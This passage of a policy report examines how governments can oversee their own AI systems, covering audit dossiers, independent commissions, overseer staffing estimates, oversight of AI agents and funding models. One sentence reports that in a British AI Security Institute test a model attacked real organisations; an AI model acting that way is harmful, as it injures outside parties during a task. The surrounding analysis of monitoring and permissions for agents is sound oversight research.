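The team at first assumed that one federal body would be better than fifty state ones. It changed its mind largely because an oversight body may be easier to create at the state or city level in the current political climate. In its final design, a federal body sets basic standards and evaluates products sold nationwide, while state bodies adapt the standards to local law and monitor how police and courts use the tools. American environmental law already divides federal and state work this way.

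State-led oversight risks being inconsistent. A vendor whose risk score fails a review in one state can sell it in another, and a small state may not be able to retain any experts. Astrachan and colleagues argue that federal standards, shared evaluations and regular meetings would keep the states coordinated. That is reasonable if the federal body exists, but they turned to the states because creating one is difficult. A better answer is their passing suggestion that national associations of prosecutors, governors or court administrators could pool expertise without waiting for Congress.

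They also give a little too much weight to advice that agencies follow. They report that an advisory board on the FBI's criminal justice databases has had more than 96% of its recommendations adopted. That rate may show how much influence advice can have, but a board that works so closely with the people it advises may seldom recommend anything they dislike.

### Audits that courts can rely on

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) starts from the older problem that modern governments need experts whose work judges, legislators and the public cannot easily follow. American law has therefore made agencies document their procedures, and the amount of documentation has grown. When the government recently revised its limit for fine particles in the air, it spent three years changing one number, dealt with 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation.

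Caputo thinks AI could make expert government easier to check, provided that someone audits the AI. The plan has three layers:

- **Internal audit units** in each agency would set requirements for its records and check that staff meet them.
- **External auditors**, meaning GAO and the inspectors general, would investigate failures and judge whether the internal audits are good enough.
- **A central office**, perhaps within the White House budget office, would review high-impact systems, such as those that decide on benefits or immigration.

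The agency would keep what Caputo calls a Model and System Dossier for each important system. It would record the system's purpose, data, error rates for different groups, stress tests, monitoring plan and changes, as well as who is responsible and what the vendor refuses to disclose. The agency would have to give public notice of any significant change and explain it. This would apply, for example, to an update that cut the share of disability claims a system approves from 60% to 52%, even if the written rules had stayed the same.

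If an agency had kept the file properly and obtained an independent audit, judges would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. Caputo calls this "deference to audit". A claimant could still win by showing a specific flaw that the auditors had missed. The presumption would give agencies a selfish reason to welcome auditors, which most existing schemes do not do.

Caputo admits that it is odd to fix too much procedure with more procedure, but argues that reviewing human decisions takes more work with every extra case, while one audit of a model can cover 5,000 claims or 500,000. Caputo concedes that if audits become more expensive as fast as systems become more complex, the plan fails and the file only adds paperwork. Frequent updates are one reason to doubt the plan, because each significant update could require repeating part of the audit.

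A complete file can also be wrong. OxRec's developers had published a careful validation, but the faults were in software that nobody had checked against it. Courts should therefore defer only to auditors who have run the system themselves. The plan's oversight bodies are also not equally independent, because the internal units, the central office and the inspectors general would all answer to the president, and only GAO is outside the executive branch.

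Caputo's section on remedies deals with a problem the AP has faced, which is how to correct a faulty system without shutting it down. A court can order a specific repair and let the rest of the system keep running. Cancelling every decision the system has made could leave millions of people waiting for new ones. A regulator that is afraid to switch off a hundred tax models could issue similarly narrow orders, requiring the tax authority to justify or drop one selection rule at a time.

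### A commissioner for government AI

Just Security's *Government Use of AI is Expanding*, an article written under the Biden administration's rules, compares existing agencies with a new one. It accepts that agencies should assess their own systems first, because outsiders struggle to understand an office's routines. But someone else has to check the assessment, because managers under pressure to cut budgets may treat it as a form to complete and may not want to abandon a tool that has already cost a lot of money.

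According to the article, administrative law judges, who already hear disputes about agencies' decisions, would be slow and expensive as overseers, and lawsuits do not encourage cooperation. The budget office and GAO know the government well, and GAO has the advantage of belonging to Congress, but it is unclear whether either has enough authority to change how all agencies behave.

Just Security therefore suggests a new commission modelled on the information commissioners who enforce people's right to see government documents. These commissioners write standards for officials in every agency, hear appeals from people whose requests an agency has refused, and can often order the agency to comply. An AI commission would set standards, and would review agencies' risk assessments once or twice a year or when someone complains. It would add powers like the AP's to Canada's early self-assessment.

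A new commission for government AI alone would cost money, need political support and have to fit in with many existing regulators. The privacy board, the most similar American body, has often had too few members to make decisions. The article responds that AI will change government so much that some official body must be able to oppose its use, "in an adversarial way if need be". It adds that information commissions offer a tested set of protections, because governments that turn against democracy often attack them early.

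In the United States, that reply became much weaker on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, as Caputo describes, the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. A federal AI commissioner with power to give orders would now probably serve at the president's pleasure. GAO is protected from the president, but Congress cannot give it executive powers. A federal overseer therefore seems unable to have both binding power and protection from the president. The US Sentencing Commission, which is in the judicial branch, might be a model for combining them, though Astrachan and colleagues expect its structure to be hard to copy for AI. The ruling does not stop other countries or American states from trying the idea, and some of those states already have information commissions.

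### How common independent oversight bodies are

Only about a fifth of the 135 countries studied in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) have independent oversight bodies for AI. The report counts 28 such countries in one part and 29 in another, without explaining the difference.

Researchers in each country searched for public evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. They first looked for national AI frameworks, which could be laws, strategies or just guidelines, and found them in 104 countries. They then recorded what each government had done to put its frameworks into practice. An independent oversight body counted as one kind of action, and training courses and workshops, which 70 countries had, counted as another.

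The count is only a rough guide to how many countries oversee their own government's AI. It may be too high because the frameworks cover all uses of AI, so it could include bodies that supervise only companies. It may also leave out audit offices and privacy regulators that examine government algorithms under older laws. It ends too early to include Australia's federal committee, and it would not include a city office like New York's. The count also does not show whether a body can give orders or see any code.

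Disclosure requirements are rarer still. Adams and colleagues found that only 24 of the countries (18%) have a framework that requires the government to disclose its algorithmic systems. In the rest, even a well-staffed overseer might have trouble finding out which systems to examine.

They also found credible evidence that governments in 35 countries had used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks to rights or democracy, most often for mass biometric surveillance. The list includes Australia, Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States, the five countries in the comparison. Their oversight bodies evidently did not prevent these uses, and some had no authority over them. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that misuse is easier to document where governments are more open and campaigners can work freely, so the list does not show that the five behave worse than countries missing from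 it.

### Which approach suits which government

Advice on which model a government should choose is mostly inference, because seven cases are too few to separate the effect of an oversight body's powers from the effects of its staff and subject matter.

**Agency-led review** suits a government that is launching many systems and has few experts. Jackson and colleagues argue that a central team makes the best use of scarce expertise and helps small agencies most, but that departments judge risks in their own field better. The cases suggest two further conditions, though these are inferences: the central team should be able to examine systems that agencies have rated low-risk, and it should publish its advice. Otherwise, a department can avoid scrutiny fairly easily.

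Agency-led review may be enough by itself when the system can do little harm to the people it assesses. New Zealand's accident insurer, ACC, lets AI approve claims but passes to staff every claim the AI would refuse. An error by the AI alone will therefore usually cost the insurer money rather than deprive an injured person of payments. The main risk to claimants is that staff simply agree with the AI's refusals, so ACC should check how often staff overturn them.

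Regulator-led oversight is slow, but it is worth the delay when people cannot avoid the system, the harm is hard to undo and the agency has ignored earlier findings. The Dutch tax authority meets all three conditions. A regulator with the legal power to compel an agency may still not use it. The caution of the AP, the Dutch data protection regulator, suggests that regulators need to be able to issue orders narrow enough to avoid stopping an essential service. A regulator also needs a head whom the government cannot easily dismiss, so this approach is now a poor fit for the American federal government.

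**Audit offices** suit governments whose legislatures read the reports and act on them, and they are especially useful for secret systems. The phone records case supports this, though it is only one case and did not involve AI. A further inference is that audit offers weak protection where the governing party controls the legislature and ignores critical findings.

A testing institute makes sense when many departments build on the same few general-purpose models, because the departments can all use the results of one set of tests. The British case shows why each department must still test its finished tool.

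A government that is not ready to create a new body could start with its existing audit office. It could give the auditors a legal right to run the software, including vendors' software, and ask them to test a random sample of the systems that agencies rate as harmless. No country in the comparison is known to do this routinely. The results would show how reliable the agencies' own ratings are, and the Canadian, Australian and American schemes all depend on those ratings.

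## The staff, money and access that oversight requires

An audit office that gains the legal right to run other agencies' software still needs someone who knows how to run it and a secure computer to run it on. Regulators, inspectorates and central review teams have much the same needs. If any of these needs is not met, even a strong legal mandate can be useless.

### What an overseer needs

An overseer needs programmers and statisticians who can run a system themselves and compare its results with the ones it should produce. Without them, the overseer can only check that the paperwork is complete, which would not have exposed OxRec's swapped formulas. A legal duty doesn't supply the skills to carry it out. In testimony on New York City's open data programme, *Council Should Fund 11 Full-Time Open Data Staff* (2026), the campaign group Reinvent Albany credits the city with the world's first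 open data law but argues that a shortage of staff, above all developers, is still undermining it.

Finding the mistake in Robodebt required legal expertise. The software averaged people's income as its designers intended, so a programmer who reran it would have got the same debts. Lawyers who knew the welfare rules noticed the mistake before the scheme began. Someone who has worked in a benefits office can add practical knowledge, for example that many claimants no longer have their old payslips.

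These experts need access to data, code and logs, which are automatic records of what a system did in each case. A useful log includes the software version, the information the system used, its result and any change that staff made afterwards. Vendors often hold the logs, so the agency has to secure access in the contract. *The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape* (Albous, Alboloushi and Lacheret, 2025), a study of Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), recommends that the UAE's contracts require vendors to keep logs and track software versions. It also recommends that agencies keep records of decisions for as long as people can appeal. If people have a year to appeal but the vendor deletes its logs after 90 days, an investigator may be unable to find out why the system refused a claim six months earlier.

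Benefit files contain medical and financial details, so the overseer also needs an isolated computer for testing a vendor's software with real records. Without one, its staff must either work on the agency's machines, where the agency controls what they can install and see, or use invented data that may leave out the difficult cases. Isolation also protects outsiders. In one test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a model attacked real organisations.

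Governments can struggle to spend the money they have for computing. Kuwaiti officials told Albous and colleagues that accounting rules treat rented AI processors as long-term assets. Agencies cannot move unspent money of this kind to another purpose during the year, and they lose it when the year ends. Much of the 2024–25 budget for digital innovation went unused. An overseer under the same rules could fail to get the computing power it had budgeted for.

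A steady budget matters because reviews and monitoring take years. The NYC Department of Investigation, which looks for corruption and waste in the city government, had 588 budgeted staff in the 2020 financial year and has 444 in the plan for 2027, a fall of 24%. It describes almost all its units as severely understaffed, though it is asking for money and so has a reason to stress its needs. An AI overseer that lost a quarter of its staff would probably finish the reviews that have deadlines and neglect monitoring, because few people would notice if monitoring lapsed.

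People affected by a system sometimes discover a fault before any official does, but the overseer may never hear about it if they have no way to complain. Albous and colleagues want UAE agencies to publish deadlines for answering complaints, let people take unresolved ones to an independent ombudsman, and release anonymised complaint figures every quarter. The figures are useful even if most complaints are wrong. If complaints about one system rise from two a month to thirty, the overseer has good reason to examine that system's logs.

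### How many people it takes

The number of staff needed is roughly the total days of review work divided by the days one person works in a year. The workload in this example is invented.

| Task | Number a year | Days for each | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review new systems before launch | 40 | 20 | 800 |
| Monitor systems in use | 150 | 4 | 600 |
| Investigate incidents | 10 | 15 | 150 |
| **Total** | | | **1,550** |

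If each person works 200 days a year, the overseer needs 1,550 ÷ 200 = 7.75 people. This leaves out managers and time spent writing standards or answering the public.

The result depends heavily on how thorough the reviews are. Twenty days might be enough to read the documents and run a prepared test. If the reviewers also have to build their own test data and compare the code with the rules, a review could easily take 40 days. The overseer would then need 11.75 people.

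The monitoring workload also grows over time, because systems stay in use after their first review. If agencies launch 40 systems a year and retire none, the overseer will have 350 live systems to monitor after five years instead of 150. Even with 20-day reviews, it will again need 11.75 people. If the government fixes the number of posts when it creates the office, monitoring will therefore get worse as systems accumulate.

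New York City budgeted six posts for its new office, fewer than this example requires, but the city has fewer known systems. The latest list from the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation includes 31 new tools and 55 older ones. At the same number of days per task, these tools and ten incidents would occupy about five people, leaving one to write the city's standards and deal with the public. If each new tool took 40 days, the same workload would require about eight people, and the list may well be incomplete.

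### Why AI agents strain one-off approvals

The estimate assumes that a system behaves much the same from one review to the next. AI agents are less predictable, because they choose many of their own steps. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, which considers whether government offices are equipped to oversee such agents, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. They recruited all six through a course on AI in government that Schmitz coordinated.

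The officials described oversight as a series of approvals. Specialists in data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility often work in separate units and can veto projects. Project teams consult them at particular moments, such as when a project begins, starts using a new kind of data or adds a feature. The officials generally did not regard oversight as a task that continues after approval. Only one of the six mentioned an AI-specific body with formal authority in their organisation.

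Relations between project teams and these units were often adversarial. Some officials admitted to "self-censorship", reducing a project's scope before the specialists saw it. This may remove some real risks, but it also means the specialists know less about what their colleagues want to build.

Suppose a housing office uses an agent to process 2,000 applications a week. The agent takes about 12 steps for each one, such as looking up a tax record, writing to a landlord and updating the file. That makes 24,000 steps a week. If one step in a thousand involves something the approval did not cover, such as an unfamiliar database, the specialists would receive 24 new questions a week about a single system. They could not answer that many, and the agent may have completed the step before anyone replies. Its work also crosses departments, so the housing office, the tax office and the IT department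 may each think another is responsible for a mistake.

Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the staff whose work an agent supports should do much of the daily oversight, while central specialists would still handle tasks such as pre-launch testing and occasional audits. But officials in the study reported that staff outside digital units have heavy workloads and few digital skills, which is a reason to worry about this plan. The agent may also influence the judgement of the people checking it, much as Green found with simpler algorithms. Schmitz and colleagues therefore want tools that describe an agent's actions in terms the office's staff use, and leave technical measurements to the specialists.

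The study's six officials had all taken a course on AI, and they cannot represent German government, let alone other countries. They described how their offices oversee ordinary digital projects, and the study did not observe AI agents at work. Its conclusions about agents are therefore predictions, reasoned from the officials' accounts and earlier research.

More recent evidence consists mainly of officials' opinions. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October that the department no longer had the resources to keep a person involved in AI tasks. Rojas would instead give AI agents as few permissions as possible, monitor them continuously, and let them work alone only if the agency manages its risks well. That could work in an agency with strong controls,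 but five months earlier the department's inspector general had found that the department put introducing AI ahead of security and governance. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at the US border agency, spoke at the same event in favour of keeping people involved.

In *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), an OECD working group of digital government officials warns that agents' abilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), a guide for American state and local agencies, includes an accessible audit trail among its four basic principles and links different types of change to different review paths. An overseer could likewise let an agency reword an agent's instructions without a new review, but require one before the agent gains access to another database or the power to make payments.

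More frequent checks need more staff. If ten of the 150 live systems in the staffing example were agents that needed two days of checks a month, each would take 24 days a year instead of four, and the overseer would need one more full-time person for those ten systems.

### Two attempts to measure capacity

*Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) proposes Institutional Alignment Readiness, a way to judge whether an agency is ready to use a particular AI system. A team that includes technical staff, compliance experts, frontline workers and an outside reviewer would assess five conditions before a pilot begins.

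| Condition | What the team checks | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Who can approve a launch, and whether the system suits daily work | A working system waits months for approvals |
| Data | Whether the agency can obtain representative data | The model cannot spread beyond a few sites |
| Human oversight | Whether qualified reviewers can overrule the system | Human review exists only in name |
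| Money | Who pays for maintenance and retraining | The system ends with its pilot |
| Law | Whether the data use is legal and people can challenge results | The agency has to delay or suspend the launch |

The five conditions come from two projects in a large public school system. One uses ordinary photographs to estimate young pupils' body measurements, so that staff can refer children who may need help. The team collected data and began developing a model within two months, but then needed more than six months to collect data at additional schools. The other project analyses recordings of children reading aloud to find early signs of learning difficulties. Before any wider launch, internal reviewers wanted rules on who could see a child's risk score, how to avoid stigmatising labels and where to refer the child.

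The team decides whether the system is not ready, or is ready for internal tests, a limited pilot or wider use, without calculating a total score. Illegal data sharing might stop a project, while a shortage of trained operators might only limit it to a pilot. This is better than averaging scores, because a generous budget cannot make up for breaking the law.

Legara and colleagues acknowledge that their method has not been validated. They derived the conditions from the same two projects that illustrate them, and neither system has moved beyond limited use. Their claim that all five conditions are necessary is plausible, but two projects cannot establish it.

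*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for scoring a country's AI policy. Evaluators collect the country's official laws, strategies, budgets and guidance up to a fixed date, then score them on 25 criteria. The criterion for institutional capacity has four parts: a dedicated oversight body, its independence and authority, its resources and expertise, and coordination between agencies. Evaluators score each part from 1 to 5. For resources, a country gets a 2 if its policies acknowledge the need for money and experts but promise neither. It gets a 5 if they guarantee substantial long-term funding, require specific expertise, and include plans to recruit, train and keep staff.

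Averaging can hide a lack of resources that would prevent oversight. A country that scores 5 on three parts and 1 on resources gets an average of 4 for institutional capacity, even if its overseer has no money to hire anyone. Institutional capacity also accounts for only a thirtieth of the overall score under the standard weights, so a country with the lowest mark for capacity and perfect marks for everything else would still score about 4.87 out of 5. Prabhakar and colleagues reduce this problem by telling readers to look at the detailed scores before the total.

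Prabhakar and colleagues' method covers only what governments have written down. For example, the American privacy board would have scored well for its legal access to secret records shortly before it lost most of its members. The researchers have not yet scored any country's complete set of policies or checked whether different evaluators would agree.

Nobody has tested either measure against outcomes. A study could use them to assess 50 agencies before each launches a system, then have the same outside auditors look for faults in every system over the next three years. The agencies' own reports would be unreliable evidence, since a well-staffed agency might find more of its faults and so appear to have performed worse. For now, both measures are more useful as lists of questions than as grades.

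### Paying for oversight and sharing experts

The *Global Index on Responsible AI* found that governments increasingly see a need to regulate AI in the market, but not to account for how they use it in exercising their own power. This may help explain why oversight of government AI is often short of money and staff. The Pentagon, for example, had filled only three of ten posts in its Responsible AI division.

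Albous and colleagues suggest reserving 5 to 10% of the UAE's documented savings from AI for oversight. The money would pay for audits, an ombudsman service and small grants to help civil society groups take part. They also propose an independent office, with its own budget, to audit algorithms. Their recommendations draw on 62 public documents and 39 interviews with officials in the UAE and Kuwait. They do not recommend the same share for Kuwait, where several bodies can already block a project and another layer of oversight might add one more veto.

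A share of savings has the advantage of growing as the government uses more AI. If each employee costs €120,000 a year, the 7.75 people in the staffing example would cost €930,000. A 5% share would cover this if agencies saved €18.6 million a year, and a 10% share if they saved €9.3 million.

However, governments cannot always spend the savings they report. Dubai reports that AI has saved it 7.7 million staff hours and 725 million dirhams, or about $196 million. That is roughly 94 dirhams an hour, which suggests that the dirham figure is largely the value of the same staff time. If employees moved to other work, Dubai still has to pay them, so it may have little cash to set aside. It also requires agencies to reinvest their documented savings in new AI projects, and the overseer would be competing with those projects for the money.

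The arrangement could also compromise the overseer's independence. Robodebt was part of a package that the Australian government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. An overseer entitled to 5 to 10% of those savings could have expected $85 million to $170 million, and would have cut its own budget by finding the scheme unlawful. Savings also arrive too late to pay for a review before launch.

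A charge on what agencies spend on AI would avoid much of this problem. Agencies would pay it when they buy or build a system, whether or not the system later succeeds. The money could go to the treasury, and the legislature could set the overseer's budget several years ahead. The overseer might still benefit from higher AI spending in general, but it would have no financial reason to approve a particular system.

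Pooling experts can reduce the cost. If ten small agencies each launch four systems a year and each review takes 20 days, each agency needs only 80 days of a reviewer's time a year. That is too little to justify a full-time specialist, but together the agencies could employ four. The reviewers would also see how the same vendor's product performs in different offices. The German officials who had worked in teams with experts from several units told Schmitz and colleagues that their projects were more successful and approvals went more smoothly.

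An expert who helps to design a system should not also judge it. Borrowed staff may hesitate to criticise the home agency that will later decide on their promotion, and that agency could recall them during an awkward review. These risks are relevant even to an established watchdog such as the Department of Investigation, whose headcount includes employees on loan from other city agencies. A fixed loan period that the home agency cannot shorten would help, as would a rule that nobody reviews their home agency's systems.

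The pool's managers need independence too. In Australia, the agency that runs the federal review committee also supports AI adoption, so reviewers employed there might feel pressure to help projects launch. An audit office or regulator would be a safer employer for the experts who review high-risk systems.
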